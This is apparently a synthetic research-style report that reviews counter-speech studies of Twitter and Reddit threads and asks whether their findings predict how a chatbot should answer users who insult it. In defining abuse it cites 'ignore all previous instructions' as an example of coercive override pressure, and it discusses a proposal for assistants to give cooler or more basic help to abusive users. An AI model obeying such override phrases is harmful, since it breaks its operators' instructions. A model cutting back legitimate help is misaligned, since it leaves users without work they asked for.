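# Does counter-speech research predict how a chatbot should answer abusive users?

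## The question and what a positive answer would require

Counter-speech researchers study how people answer hateful or hostile posts online and what happens in the discussion afterwards, usually to find out which replies are worth writing. Chatbot designers face what looks like much the same problem, because users also insult, threaten and sexually harass chatbots, and the chatbot has to give some answer. If findings about people answering people also applied to chatbots, designers could use them to decide what a chatbot should say.

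Suppose a user asks an assistant to debug a short program, and the program still crashes after the assistant has offered two fixes. The user writes that the assistant is useless and keeps making the same mistake. The assistant could apologize, or it could calmly state what went wrong and try a third fix. It could set a boundary, which means saying explicitly that the user's tone or treatment is not acceptable. It could redirect the user by moving the conversation to a new topic or back to the task. Or it could end the conversation.

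Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, use nearly the same example, and their coding scheme has two categories for how it ends. In a soft withdrawal, the assistant stops work but writes that it can help when the user is ready. In a hard disengagement, it writes only that it will leave the conversation and offers no way to resume. Both terms describe what the assistant writes. Announcing the end of a chat does not close it unless the service has built that function, as some have for a narrow range of abuse. A reply can also combine options, such as correcting the code and objecting to the tone, and a reply can say the assistant is available without doing any work on the program.

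Some replies are easy to rule out. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes two ways a model can lose its composure with a hostile user. It can turn inward, abasing itself, spiraling into apologies or giving up the task, or it can turn outward, with sarcasm and insults of its own. The alternative is to stay calm and address the criticism, correct the work or set a boundary. The harder part of the choice remains open, because a model can be equally composed whether it fixes the code without comment or objects to the word "useless".

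### What the terms cover

Counter-speech is a direct reply to hateful or hostile speech, meant to weaken it or discourage more of it. This definition closely follows that of the Dangerous Speech Project, a US research group that studies how speech can raise the risk of violence between groups. The Future of Free Speech's *About Counterspeech*, part of a toolkit for activists and internet users, lists it beside several others, which differ on whether counter-speech must be civil and whether it must answer a particular post. The definition used here doesn't require success, so a reply that provokes worse ones is still counter-speech if its writer meant to discourage them.

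Content removal takes speech away by deleting posts, filtering uploads or banning accounts, whereas counter-speech leaves the post up and responds to it. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, therefore present counter-speech as a way to limit harm while preserving freedom of expression. Closing a chatbot conversation with an abusive user is closer to a ban than to a reply, so evidence about replies in threads cannot by itself show whether closing works.

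This report also excludes counter-narratives, which offer an opposing view without responding to anyone in particular. The Future of Free Speech gives the example of a feminist essay, which opposes misogyny in general. The Council of Europe calls this "alternative speech", though the civil-liberties advocate Nadine Strossen counts it as counter-speech. A chatbot that answers an insult is always responding to a particular message, so findings about essays, videos or hashtag campaigns would be of little use to its designer.

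Abuse here means insults, threats or sexual harassment that a user aims at the chatbot itself. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, warn that "hostility" towards an AI system tends to cover several different things. One is insulting or threatening the assistant. Another is coercive pressure, which means using commands, false authority or override prompts to try to force a chatbot's behaviour, with or without insults. An order to ignore all previous instructions is an example. A third is requesting harmful content. A user who politely asks for racist jokes is not abusing the chatbot, while the user with the crashing program is, even though the request for help is legitimate.

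A peer is a speaker with the same standing as the person they are answering, such as another user in the same thread. A bystander reads an exchange without being its author or its target. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about bystanders who decide to step in, and about software that could help them do it. That use of AI is easy to confuse with the coding case, in which an assistant replies to a user who has just called it useless. A program that drafts a reply to a racist post is helping people defend others, whereas the coding assistant is responding to an insult aimed at itself.

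### A public thread and a private chat

Hate speech in a thread attacks people as members of a group. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2023), a study of German Twitter, defines it by grounds such as supposed race, ethnic origin, gender, religion or political belief. The Future of Free Speech points out that a child who tells her mother "I hate you" falls outside such definitions, because the feeling is about the mother herself and not a group she belongs to. The user with the broken program is closer to the child, because the insult is about the assistant's own work. The assistant is also both the target and the one who has to reply, while in a thread these are often different people.

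Public threads also have readers, and most of the counter-speakers whom the Dangerous Speech Project interviewed for *Goals of Counterspeech* write for them. Readers usually outnumber the people posting hatred and can come across the exchange long afterwards. Counter-speakers also believe that these readers hold more moderate views and are easier to persuade. A private chat normally has no such readers. The operator may keep a log, but nobody whose opinion the user might care about is reading along. Some stock replies would therefore be untrue in a private chat, such as "Remember that those you care about can see this post too", one of the examples that Obermaier and colleagues collect. Another asks the attacker to keep in mind the "people of flesh and blood on the other side of the screen", which a language model could not truthfully write about itself.

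A counter-speaker in a thread can post once and leave. Some also get help from others. Members of #iamhere, a network of volunteer counter-speakers on Facebook, post in the same threads and "like" one another's comments so that hateful ones become less visible. A chatbot has no such support, and it must reply to every message while the conversation stays open. But it also provides help that the user wants, which it can continue, reduce or stop. A peer arguing about immigration under a news article has nothing comparable to withhold.

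Some human cases fall between public counter-speech and a chatbot's replies to abuse. Hasnain Kazim, a German journalist, has answered hundreds of hate messages, sometimes at length and often with jokes. He is both the target and the speaker, and the exchanges begin in private, as they do with a chatbot. But most of the writers attack him as a Muslim, which he is not, and he has given some of the correspondence an audience by publishing it.

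Hostile people also want different things. Reconquista Germanica, an organised far-right group active on German Twitter, set out to disrupt political discussions, so it might well have welcomed angry replies. The user in the coding case wants a program that runs, so a working fix would remove the grievance altogether, which no reply to Reconquista Germanica could have done. Other users may be venting, amusing themselves or testing the chatbot's limits, and a designer cannot always tell which.

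In the literature review *Counterspeech*, Buerger (2024) considers counter-speech effective if it keeps members of the audience from joining in the hateful speech or brings out more counter-speech. Most counter-speakers Buerger has interviewed agree. Neither effect is possible in a private chat, so the chatbot designer is left with the more obvious standard, a change in the beliefs or behaviour of the person who wrote the hateful message. Buerger sets that standard aside, and most counter-speakers do not treat it as their main goal.

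### Four assumptions behind the inference

The argument for applying counter-speech research to chatbots is roughly that certain replies precede less hostility in threads, so a chatbot that gives such replies should meet less abuse. Lasser and colleagues, for instance, found the least subsequent hate after plain opinions without insults, which suggests that the assistant should answer "useless" with a plain, calm sentence. But an opinion about refugee policy has no clear equivalent in a debugging session, and "the second fix missed an empty input" may or may not count as one. Even if it does, four further things have to be true for the argument to hold.

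For the research to carry over, the hostility has to be of the same kind in both settings. Hatred of a group may rest on beliefs about that group, which a counter-speaker can dispute or show to conflict with a shared norm. The coding user's insult is a response to two failed fixes, so there is not much to dispute. Abuse of chatbots also varies. A finding from online threads might apply to a slur but not to a complaint about bad code, or to sexual harassment by someone who has no task for the chatbot.

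A positive answer requires that the same words work whether a person or a chatbot says them. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Research Review* explains counter-speech through discourse norms, the unwritten rules about what a group's members find acceptable to say. In this account, a reply works by shifting people's beliefs about those rules, and its effect depends partly on the speaker, including the speaker's race and perceived popularity or authority. A chatbot may not belong to any group whose disapproval a user would mind. It might conceivably do better than a person in some respects, since it need not appear to belong to a rival camp, but that would also need evidence.

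A positive answer requires that researchers measure the outcome the designer wants. Lasser and colleagues measured hate speech in the next reply, in the rest of the discussion and over the following days, so much of it came from people other than the original poster. They also used a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how rude or disrespectful a text is. A thread's scores on measures like these can improve because hostile people calm down, or because they leave and civil people arrive, and Buerger notes that many studies of how civil and uncivil behaviour spreads online have trouble distinguishing the two. A chat has only one user, so if that user leaves, there is no later conversation to score, and the designer does not know whether the reply soothed the user or drove them away.

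Finally, the wording of the reply has to cause the result. People who write calm replies choose where to write them. They may prefer milder posts, or threads that were already cooling down, in which case a decline that would have happened anyway would be attributed to the calm wording. Lasser and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by matching, which means comparing cases that are alike in other measured respects, but their data are still observational. In a chat, the reply to the coding user also contains code, so if the next message is friendly, the sentence about the insult may have had nothing to do with it.

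A positive answer requires all four assumptions to hold, at least roughly, for the type of abuse in question. The evidence for testing each one comes from comparisons of human and automated speakers, logs of what users have typed at chatbots, and experiments that vary the reply.

### Three goals that can conflict

A designer would still have to decide what the reply is for. It might aim to make the user's next message less hostile, to finish the task, which here means producing a program that runs, or to avoid condoning abuse regardless of what the user does next.

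Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, argue for the last of these. People hold their friends to standards. They may speak up when a friend is abusive to a service worker, and may keep their distance from a friend who behaves badly. An assistant that stays equally warm whatever the user writes does neither. Lange and colleagues fear that abuse without repercussions may come to seem normal, and that users may start to expect the same lack of boundaries from other people. They conclude that support should depend on the user's conduct. An assistant could distance itself, with a cooler tone or more basic help; disengage, by refusing certain requests; or discourage, by offering corrective feedback. The response should be proportionate to the offence and normally start mild.

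This argument is about protecting the user and third parties, so it does not depend on whether a chatbot can be hurt or whether the user's next message is less abusive. Lange and colleagues describe the rationale for their graded scheme as normative rather than empirical, so an experiment in which objections failed to reduce insults would not refute it. The worry about spillover to other people, however, is a claim about what users go on to do, and it could be wrong. Lange and colleagues also leave open how to weigh accountability against helpfulness, which is the problem the designer faces.

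In the coding case, the goals soon conflict. Correcting the program without comment may finish the task, but it lets the insult pass. Objecting to the insult risks starting a quarrel about manners while the program still crashes, and a user who has received two bad fixes has a fair complaint, even if it is expressed as an insult. Giving more basic help, as a form of distancing, directly undermines the task. A hard disengagement that really closes the chat prevents any further hostile messages in it, so a designer who counted only hostile messages would have to rank it as the best reply.

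## Which replies are followed by less hostility in online threads

Studies of online threads are most relevant to the first of these goals, a less hostile next message. The most detailed evidence comes from Lasser and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, November 2025), who collected 130,127 discussions from German Twitter, with 1,150,469 tweets by 130,548 users, dating from January 2015 to December 2018. Each discussion began with a tweet by a German news organisation, journalist, blogger or politician. Immigration was the main controversy of those years, and for part of the time two organised groups fought over it in the replies. Reconquista Germanica became active around the start of 2017, and in April 2018 other citizens founded Reconquista Internet to oppose it.

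The researchers saved the tweets soon after people posted them. When they later returned to the same period, much of the content had disappeared and Twitter had banned or suspended many of the people who wrote it. A study of the surviving tweets would have missed much of the hostility.

### Sorting a million tweets

Annotators labelled 15,692 of the tweets, and the researchers trained language models on those labels to score the rest. One classifier estimated the probability that a tweet contained hate speech, and another estimated which strategy of argument it used. The strategies included plain opinion, constructive comments, sarcasm and insults. A plain opinion states a view without insults and need not offer facts. A constructive comment gives information, asks an honest question, points out consequences, exposes a contradiction, or calls somebody out for their behaviour or choice of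 words. Sarcasm includes irony and cynicism. Other classifiers detected emotions and mentions of the writer's own group or an opposing one. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, a Google service.

These categories are an awkward fit for the coding case. "The second fix missed an empty input" is information the user can check, so it would probably count as a constructive comment rather than as plain opinion, the strategy with the best results. "Please don't call me useless" calls out a choice of words, so it would be a constructive comment too. Lasser and colleagues give one result for the whole category, so their data cannot show whether correcting the code or setting a boundary works better for an assistant.

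In a 2023 preprint, Lasser and colleagues tested their classifiers on tweets that four trained annotators had labelled independently. Of 1,000 tweets, they kept only those on which at least three annotators agreed, which left 900 for hate speech and 677 for strategy of argument. For about a third of the tweets, the annotators did not agree well enough on whether the tweet was an opinion, a constructive comment or something else. The classifiers did reasonably well on the tweets that were kept. Given one tweet from a category and one from outside it, guessing would pick the right one 50% of the time. The classifiers scored the right one higher 87% of the time for hate speech, 84% for plain opinions and 78% for sarcasm.

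Herderich, Lasser and colleagues (2026) use this study as the worked example in their methods guide, *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods*. They point out that insults and threats usually have distinctive wording, whereas recognising a stereotype requires knowing the group and its cultural context. Much abuse of chatbots may therefore be easier to score than the hate speech in this corpus.

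### From a reply to the same person's next tweet

Lasser and colleagues looked for patterns at three scales. At the smallest, they compared replies by what the recipient wrote next. They also tracked hate from tweet to tweet within 3,569 discussions of at least 50 tweets, and from day to day over 1,461 days. Only the smallest scale resembles a private chat, because a private chat has only one user.

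At that scale, the unit of analysis is a sequence of three tweets in which user A posts, user B replies, and A posts again in the same discussion. The outcome is the hate or toxicity score of A's second tweet, even if A addressed it to someone other than B.

Matching is meant to allow for the chance that calm replies go to calmer people. To test plain opinions, the researchers put every reply that scored above a cut-off for opinion in a treatment group and the rest in a pool of possible controls. They matched each treated reply to the one in the pool with the most similar circumstances, including the hate, toxicity, strategy and emotion scores of A's first tweet, the tweet's position in the discussion, the size of the discussion, how much A had posted and how many replies A had received. They then compared what A wrote next in the two matched groups. They used a regression to adjust for the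 remaining differences, and widened their margins of error to allow for the classifiers' mistakes.

The matching worked well for nearly every kind of reply. According to the 2023 preprint, the two groups usually differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on each measured circumstance. For plain opinion, the strategy that came out best, the groups differed somewhat more, though by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, in how far A's own first tweet was an opinion and in how inclusively it referred to groups. If people who state their views calmly tend to get calm views in return, part of the apparent benefit of opinion may be due to A's own habits. The regression should correct for some of this.

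Two features of the sample matter for a chatbot. First, Lasser and colleagues did not require A's first tweet to be hateful. The baseline probability of hate speech in the corpus was about 20%, so most of the replies they compared were probably answers to tweets without any. The estimate therefore describes what tends to follow a calm reply in a heated political discussion, not specifically a calm reply to abuse. Second, the analysis included only sequences in which A tweeted again, so it left out any case where a reply drove A out of the discussion. A chat log has the same limitation when the user stops writing, because there is no later message to measure.

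For whole discussions and days, the researchers used a time-series model of a kind that economists use:

$$h_t = a + b\,t + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k\, h_{t-k} + \sum_{k=0}^{n} \gamma_k\, s_{t-k} + e_t$$

Here *h* is the level of hate at step *t*, where a step is either a tweet or a day. The first two terms capture the general level and any steady trend. The λ terms account for hate that carries over from earlier steps. *s* measures the presence of a feature such as plain opinions, and the γ terms estimate how much more or less hate accompanies it. The last term is the error. Lasser and colleagues say that these models do not support causal interpretations. The daily results need particular caution because *s* and *h* come from the same tweets. Days on which many people give opinions without insults will tend to have less hate even if nobody has influenced anyone else.

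### What followed each kind of reply

Plain opinions had the best results at all three scales. People who received one were less likely to write something hateful or toxic in their next tweet, and hate and toxicity were lower in discussions and on days with more plain opinions.

The effects on the next tweet look small, though Lasser and colleagues call them relatively large against a baseline of about 20%. A hypothetical fall of two percentage points, for example, would remove a tenth of the hate. At the larger scales, too, the effects were mostly immediate, appearing in the next tweet or on the same day and typically not extending to later tweets or days. If the same held in a chat, the assistant would have to stay calm at every turn to keep the benefit.

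Constructive comments lowered toxicity in the next tweet and over days, but they raised extremity of speech at all three scales. Extremity is how closely a tweet resembles the language of the two organised groups. Lasser and colleagues suggest that people who meet evidence against a firm belief may look for new arguments to defend it. The coding user has no ideology to defend, so only the toxicity result seems relevant. That result is not very stable, since constructive comments raised the toxicity of the next tweet in the 2023 preprint.

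Sarcasm was followed by less hate, toxicity and extremity mainly across whole discussions, and it tended to be most useful when organised extreme groups were present. This makes sense if sarcasm works by affecting an audience, which a private chat lacks. Other evidence is less favourable even for public threads. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, describe a study of journalists who answered uncivil comments under news stories. Polite factual answers improved readers' opinion of the discussion and made them more willing to join it, whereas sarcastic answers damaged the journalists' credibility and put readers off. The two findings can both be true, because the second concerns readers rather than the people who had been rude, but neither gives a chatbot much reason to be sarcastic.

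Any mention of the writer's own group or an opposing one tended to go with more hate and toxicity, even when the writer meant to include everyone, as in "I recommend reading our constitution. It holds for all of us." The researchers left insults out of the models because insults coincided too often with hostile statements about other groups to separate the two (the correlation was 0.74 across tweets and 0.91 across days).

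Anger, fear and disgust generally preceded worse discussion. But while Reconquista Internet was active, angry tweets were associated with less hate over the following days, perhaps because its members' indignation discouraged some of their opponents. Sadness was followed by a worse next tweet but by slightly better discourse over whole discussions and days. People who received a warm or hopeful reply were somewhat less toxic in their next tweet, but over whole discussions and days positive emotion could be associated with more hate, possibly because people used enthusiasm and pride to rally their own side. A private chat has no side to rally, so the next-tweet results are the relevant ones. They mildly support a friendly tone and count against an assistant that sounds hurt.

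Several other explanations are possible. Lasser and colleagues mention that general social norms influence what people say, and that a person's reasons for posting hate may be unrelated to what happens on social media. Classifying the text also does not reveal whether A and B already knew each other, or whether A had come from a bad day at work. Replies expressing sympathy with the victims of hate, which the randomised trials concentrate on, were too rare in the corpus to support any conclusion.

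### Hostile counter-speech on Reddit

Lasser and colleagues could not estimate what insulting replies do, but another observational study measured how toxic counter-speech was. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues examined 104 hate forums on Reddit in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024, revised 2026). They identified people whose first comment in a forum contained hate speech and grouped them by whether the first reply was counter-speech, the first reply was something else, or they got no reply. They then matched these newcomers on thirteen characteristics, such as the meaning of the comment and the person's earlier activity on Reddit, which produced 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers.

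Newcomers who received counter-speech were slightly less likely to post in another thread of the same forum, with an average effect of −2.0%. Those who received replies containing hate speech were more likely to do so, with an effect of +3.1%. Hickey and colleagues speculate that many newcomers are only toying with the forum's beliefs and so are easy to put off. The researchers cannot tell whether the people who left had changed their minds or gone elsewhere.

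The average toxicity of counter-speech in these forums was 88% higher than that of replies that were neither hate speech nor counter-speech, but its toxicity was not significantly related to whether newcomers stayed. When Hickey and colleagues looked only at non-toxic counter-speech, they still found the −2.0% effect. For toxic counter-speech alone, they estimated an increase in posting, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. A 2024 university news report on an earlier version of the study gave a different conclusion about toxicity.

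Within the original thread, toxicity mattered more. The more toxic the reply to a newcomer, the more likely it was to get a toxic answer, whether the reply was counter-speech, hate speech or anything else. Hickey and colleagues conclude that toxic counter-speech makes continued hostility in the same discussion more likely. Their evidence is weaker here than for who stayed, because they plotted the raw probabilities without matching and counted every answer to the reply, including answers from people other than the newcomer. An already heated thread could have produced both the toxic reply and the toxic answer. Still, the pattern agrees with what Lasser and colleagues found for angry tweets.

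Even among replies with low toxicity, counter-speech was more likely to receive a toxic answer than hate speech or other replies were. This is hardly surprising in a hate forum, because counter-speech is the reply that disagrees with the newcomer. An assistant that objects politely to an insult may well receive a hostile answer too, since the user can take the objection itself as a provocation.

Success is also different for a chatbot. A counter-speaker has achieved something if a newcomer stops posting in a racist forum, but if the coding user leaves the chat for good with a program that still crashes, the chatbot hasn't solved the user's problem.

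### What the randomised trials add

Random assignment deals with the calmer-people problem. When chance decides who gets which reply, the groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a difference in their later behavior can be attributed to the reply.

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, ran a trial on 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Some users received a reply that appealed to empathy, some a warning about consequences and some a humorous reply, while a control group received none. The empathetic replies increased deletion of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced xenophobic posting over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Both effects are small, and the humorous replies and warnings had no consistent effect.

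In Hangartner and colleagues' trial, "empathy" means empathy with the people under attack. Schirch and colleagues complain that some academic papers leave it unclear whether the empathy is for the victims or for the attacker. This distinction is crucial for a chatbot, since a reply such as "I can see why two failed fixes are frustrating" expresses empathy with the attacker. Hangartner and colleagues did not test such replies, so their trial is not evidence that an assistant should answer insults by sympathising with the user.

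Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), a team that overlapped with the earlier one, followed up the empathy result in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they collected xenophobic tweets from users who were probably in the United States. They checked by hand that each tweet attacked people over a trait such as religion, ethnicity or nationality. They then randomly assigned each user to one of four kinds of reply or to a control group that received none. Unlike trials that varied who replied or had an AI write the reply, this one used the same six human-run accounts throughout, with profile pictures of distant figures seen from behind. The replies were public and arrived within a day.

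Three of the four kinds of reply asked the user to take the perspective of the people under attack. One told the user to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the targeted group, such as an Asian American. Another asked the user to remember the last time someone had attacked them on Twitter, and said that the targets must feel the same way. A third said the writer had a friend or colleague from the targeted group who received such tweets and was hurt every time. The fourth kind expressed simple disapproval, such as "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this." Of the replies in these studies, this is the closest to a chatbot setting a boundary, although it also acknowledges the user's anger.

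The original sample had 2,441 users, and 2,102 remained in the analysis. Most of the losses occurred because Twitter suspended 253 accounts before the four weeks were over. The table gives the main results for the remaining users.

| | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective messages (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the analysis | 632 | 377 | 1,093 |
| Deleted the xenophobic tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
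| Xenophobic share of their tweets over the next four weeks | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Average likes for the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Perspective messages significantly increased deletion compared with no reply, by 3.6 percentage points, or roughly one additional deletion for every 28 users who received a message. Disapproval had no significant effect, but this does not show that only perspective messages work. Far fewer users received disapproval, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and when Gennaro and colleagues compared each perspective message with disapproval directly, none of the differences in deletion was significant. The closest to significance was the message about the user's own experience of being attacked (p = 0.10).

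Neither type of reply produced a statistically significant fall in later xenophobic posts. Such posts were rare even among users who got no reply, so there was little room to reduce them further. The estimated fall after perspective messages was 0.084 standard deviations, close to the 0.1 that Hangartner and colleagues had found. The second trial therefore doesn't really contradict the first, though it couldn't rule out an effect of zero. Together, the two trials make a small reduction in later hostility plausible, but not certain enough for a designer to rely on.

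The control group is a bigger problem for applying these results to chatbots. Gennaro and colleagues decided against using a neutral reply for comparison because any reply might bring the hateful tweet more attention, so their trial compares counter-speech with no reply. A chatbot has to reply, so its designer needs to know whether one reply works better than another. The trial found no clear difference between replies.

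Deletion has no close counterpart in a chat either. A user might take an insult back, but seldom has a reason to delete it when nobody else can read it. Gennaro and colleagues also suggest that counter-speech may work partly through the audience. Perspective messages reduced the number of likes for the xenophobic tweet, and a writer who gets fewer likes may be less inclined to post such things again. Some of that reduction is automatic, because the researchers counted likes for deleted tweets as zero. To the extent that counter-speech does work through the audience, its effect would not carry over to a private chat.

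Users in the trial also answered the counter-speech 418 times, which is the closest the trial came to a second turn. Two members of the team read every answer. In 180 of them (43%), the user repeated the xenophobic message more forcefully or attacked the account that had replied. Only 13 (about 3%) were apologies, and the other 225 were neutral. None of the four kinds of reply attracted clearly more attacks than the others. The count covers only people who chose to answer, and Twitter users could ignore a stranger. A chatbot user who still wants a working program has a reason to write back, so the mix of answers in a chat could be quite different.

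### What reviews and forecasts can add

Several of these findings rest on one or two studies, so a review that pooled many trials would be valuable. The nearest recent attempt is by Schirch and colleagues, who sort replies to toxic content into 25 strategies in five groups and set out the evidence for each. They call this a meta-analysis, which normally means combining results statistically, but much of it summarises studies one by one. It is mainly useful for showing how uneven the evidence is.

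Asking the speaker a question is one of the most common replies online, but Schirch and colleagues found that few researchers have tested it. They found no research on agreeing with part of a hostile post while objecting to the rest. Such partial agreement might be almost exactly the right reply to the coding user's fair but insulting complaint.

One observational study of about 15,000 comments on Twitter and YouTube concluded that counter-speech led to positive dialogue only when it acknowledged grievances or showed positive emotion. The kinder replies may have gone to people who were already more open to dialogue. Still, the study is the closest support in this literature for an assistant that admits the user has a point.

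In another study in the review, ten former violent extremists sent personal messages to people at risk of committing violence, a setting more like a chat. Offers of assistance got a response 92% of the time, personal stories 78%, challenges to the person's ideology 42%, and messages about the negative consequences of their actions only 15%. The researchers counted responses and did not measure hostility, so an angry reply counted the same as a grateful one. The figures suggest that people keep talking to someone who offers help, which matters if the goal is to finish a task.

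A systematic review of 19 studies found that counter-narratives had a small overall effect on risk factors for violent radicalisation but did not clearly reduce intent to act violently, according to *Government‐Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism*, the published plan for a later review. Because this finding is about counter-narratives, it is little help in deciding how to answer a particular insult.

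Forecasting what follows a reply is another way to test how much its wording matters. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, trained models to forecast how uncivil a conversation would become after a given reply to hate speech. They measured incivility by counting civil and uncivil comments and the different people who wrote them. Replies followed by more incivility used different language from those followed by less, but the outcome was hard to forecast. Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, introduced measures that also took account of helpful and friendly behaviour. The best of these matched human judgement more closely than earlier measures, but forecasting was still hard.

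Newer language models might predict hostility better. A designer who knows that calm replies are followed by slightly less hostility on average across a million tweets can set a sensible default, but cannot tell from this whether a particular angry user will calm down. Bystanders make threads somewhat less predictable, and a chat has none, so a user's next message there might conceivably be easier to forecast.

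### What the findings would predict for a chatbot

The predictions below are the human findings applied to a chatbot as if it were another person in the thread. Predictions labeled "experimental" are based on comparisons between randomly assigned groups, and those labeled "observational" are based on other evidence.

1. A plain, calm statement without insults will make the user's next message slightly less hostile. The benefit will mostly be gone by the message after that, so the chatbot has to stay calm at every turn. (Observational)
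2. An insulting or otherwise toxic reply will bring more hostility in the same conversation. (Observational)
3. A reply that sounds angry, frightened, disgusted or sad will make the next message worse, while a warm one will make it a little less rude. (Observational)
4. Giving facts, asking an honest question or calling out the user's choice of words will make the next message less rude. This prediction is fragile, because the preprint and the published article disagree on it, and it does not separate fixing the code from objecting to the insult. (Observational)
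5. Remarks about groups, such as a comparison between this user and other users, will make matters worse even if they are meant kindly. (Observational)
6. Acknowledging that the user has a legitimate grievance will make a constructive conversation more likely. (Observational)
7. Asking the user to consider how the words would feel to the people they target will lead a few more users to take them back than no reply would. Any reduction in later abuse will be small and may be zero. (Experimental)
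8. Telling the user that the language is unacceptable will have no dependable effect compared with no reply, and no clear disadvantage compared with an appeal to perspective. (Experimental)
9. Jokes and warnings about consequences will have no consistent effect. (Experimental)
10. Users who respond to an objection will seldom apologise, and many will repeat the abuse or attack the chatbot for objecting. (Observational, since the figures come from a trial but describe only the users who chose to answer)

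## What changes when the reply does not come from a peer

The predictions above treat a chatbot as another person in the thread. When a person answers a hostile post, the reply can work in at least four ways. It can signal a norm by showing that the hostile user's own group disapproves of such posts. It can sway the user if it comes from someone whose approval they want. It can discourage bystanders from liking the post or joining in. And it can threaten the user's reputation, because a friend or an employer might read the exchange. These effects depend on who is speaking and who is reading, as well as on the words, so the same words may lose much of their effect when a designer copies them into a private chat.

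### Norms and the groups that hold them

Psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what people in a group commonly do, from a prescriptive norm, which is what people ought to do. A fellow user who objects to an insult provides some evidence of both, because that user belongs to the group. An objection from a chatbot is mainly evidence of how a company trained it. The chatbot can still state a prescriptive norm, like a "Quiet please" sign in a library, but its reply does not show how other users behave.

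In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of norm with a bot on Reddit. For about six months the bot monitored two forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, and replied whenever its software detected a personal attack on another user. It built its replies from prewritten pieces. Some expressed mild disapproval, to give the impression that fellow members did not accept aggression. Others appealed to general values such as respect, or asked the attacker to think of the feelings of the person attacked.

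The researchers compared 454 users who received a reply with 437 users of other forums who did not. They calculated the share of each user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and the 60 days after.

| Reply | Users | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General values | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy with the person attacked | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
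| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The three kinds of reply did not differ significantly. This is mildly encouraging for a chatbot, because an appeal to general values, which doesn't require the speaker to belong to a group, did about as well as disapproval from a fellow group member.

However, the users had little reason to think that a machine was writing to them. The researchers had bought an account with an established posting history and given it a male name, since most people on r/MensRights are men. The bot waited three to six minutes before each reply, and one of the researchers posted from the account every day on subjects such as octopuses and jazz albums. The study therefore shows what a program can achieve while people take it for a peer, and some of the bot's lines, such as "i hear you, bro", would sound absurd from an assistant that everyone knows is software.

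Even that result is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign who received a reply. The bot replied to users right after they posted an attack, whereas the researchers split the control users' comments into before and after at a random moment. The treated users may therefore have been in an unusually aggressive spell that would have passed anyway. All three treated groups did start with a higher rate of attacks than the control group. Several of the researchers also worked for Samurai Labs, the company whose software detected the attacks.

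A norm can reach people without a reply from a peer. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* describes a field experiment on r/science in which randomly chosen posts carried a reminder of the forum's norms. Those posts were 70% more likely to attract comments from new users. But such reminders also mention who enforces the rules, including moderators and other members, so a community still backs them. A private chat has only the provider's rules, and a user who has never read them may not feel bound by them.

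### Whose approval the user wants

The best evidence that the speaker matters comes from an experiment that varied the speaker but kept the message the same. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, studied 242 Twitter users who regularly tweeted offensive things and had aimed a racist slur for Black people at someone else. As far as Munger could tell, all were white men. A control group received no reply. The others received a message asking them to remember that such language hurts real people, sent from one of four types of account. The accounts had the same cartoon face with either light or dark skin, a name to match, and either at most ten followers or more than 500 followers, which Munger had bought.

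Only messages from white accounts with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. In the week after the message, the men who heard from these accounts used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Over a month the difference shrank to 0.11, and after two months Munger could no longer distinguish it from zero. The same message from a Black account, or from a white account with few followers, had no significant effect in the full sample. Among the 84 men who showed their own name or photo, a message from a Black account with few followers was followed by more slurs.

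Each group had only about 50 people, and Munger compared each one with the control group, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the other accounts did worse than the successful one. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a sentence will have the same effect whoever says it. A chatbot setting a boundary might write something close to "please remember that this language hurts people", but it resembles none of Munger's accounts. Having millions of users does not give it standing among the people whose opinion a particular user values.

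Munger also expected that a message would have less effect on anyone who suspected a bot. To prevent suspicion, he had the accounts post harmless remarks about things like strawberry season, and only three of the 242 men accused them of being bots. The expectation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

A speaker with little standing can try citing the support of people who have more. Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, ran an experiment with 957 Twitter users, most of them in the Gulf states, who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. They sent replies that appealed to either a shared Arab identity or a shared religious identity, each with or without an endorsement from elite figures. Another reply mentioned no identity, and a control group received nothing. Only the religious message with the endorsement significantly reduced anti-Shia tweets. Users who received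 it posted about 0.9 fewer of these tweets than the control group on the first day and 6.4 fewer between days 15 and 30.

A few prolific users probably account for much of the large monthly figure. Over a similar period before the experiment, users had posted about five anti-Shia tweets on average, with a median of only one. The more informative result is that the endorsement did not measurably strengthen the appeal to Arab identity. Prestige seems to have helped only when the message appealed to the right group identity. Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious elites act as "social referents", people whom others look to when working out what is acceptable.

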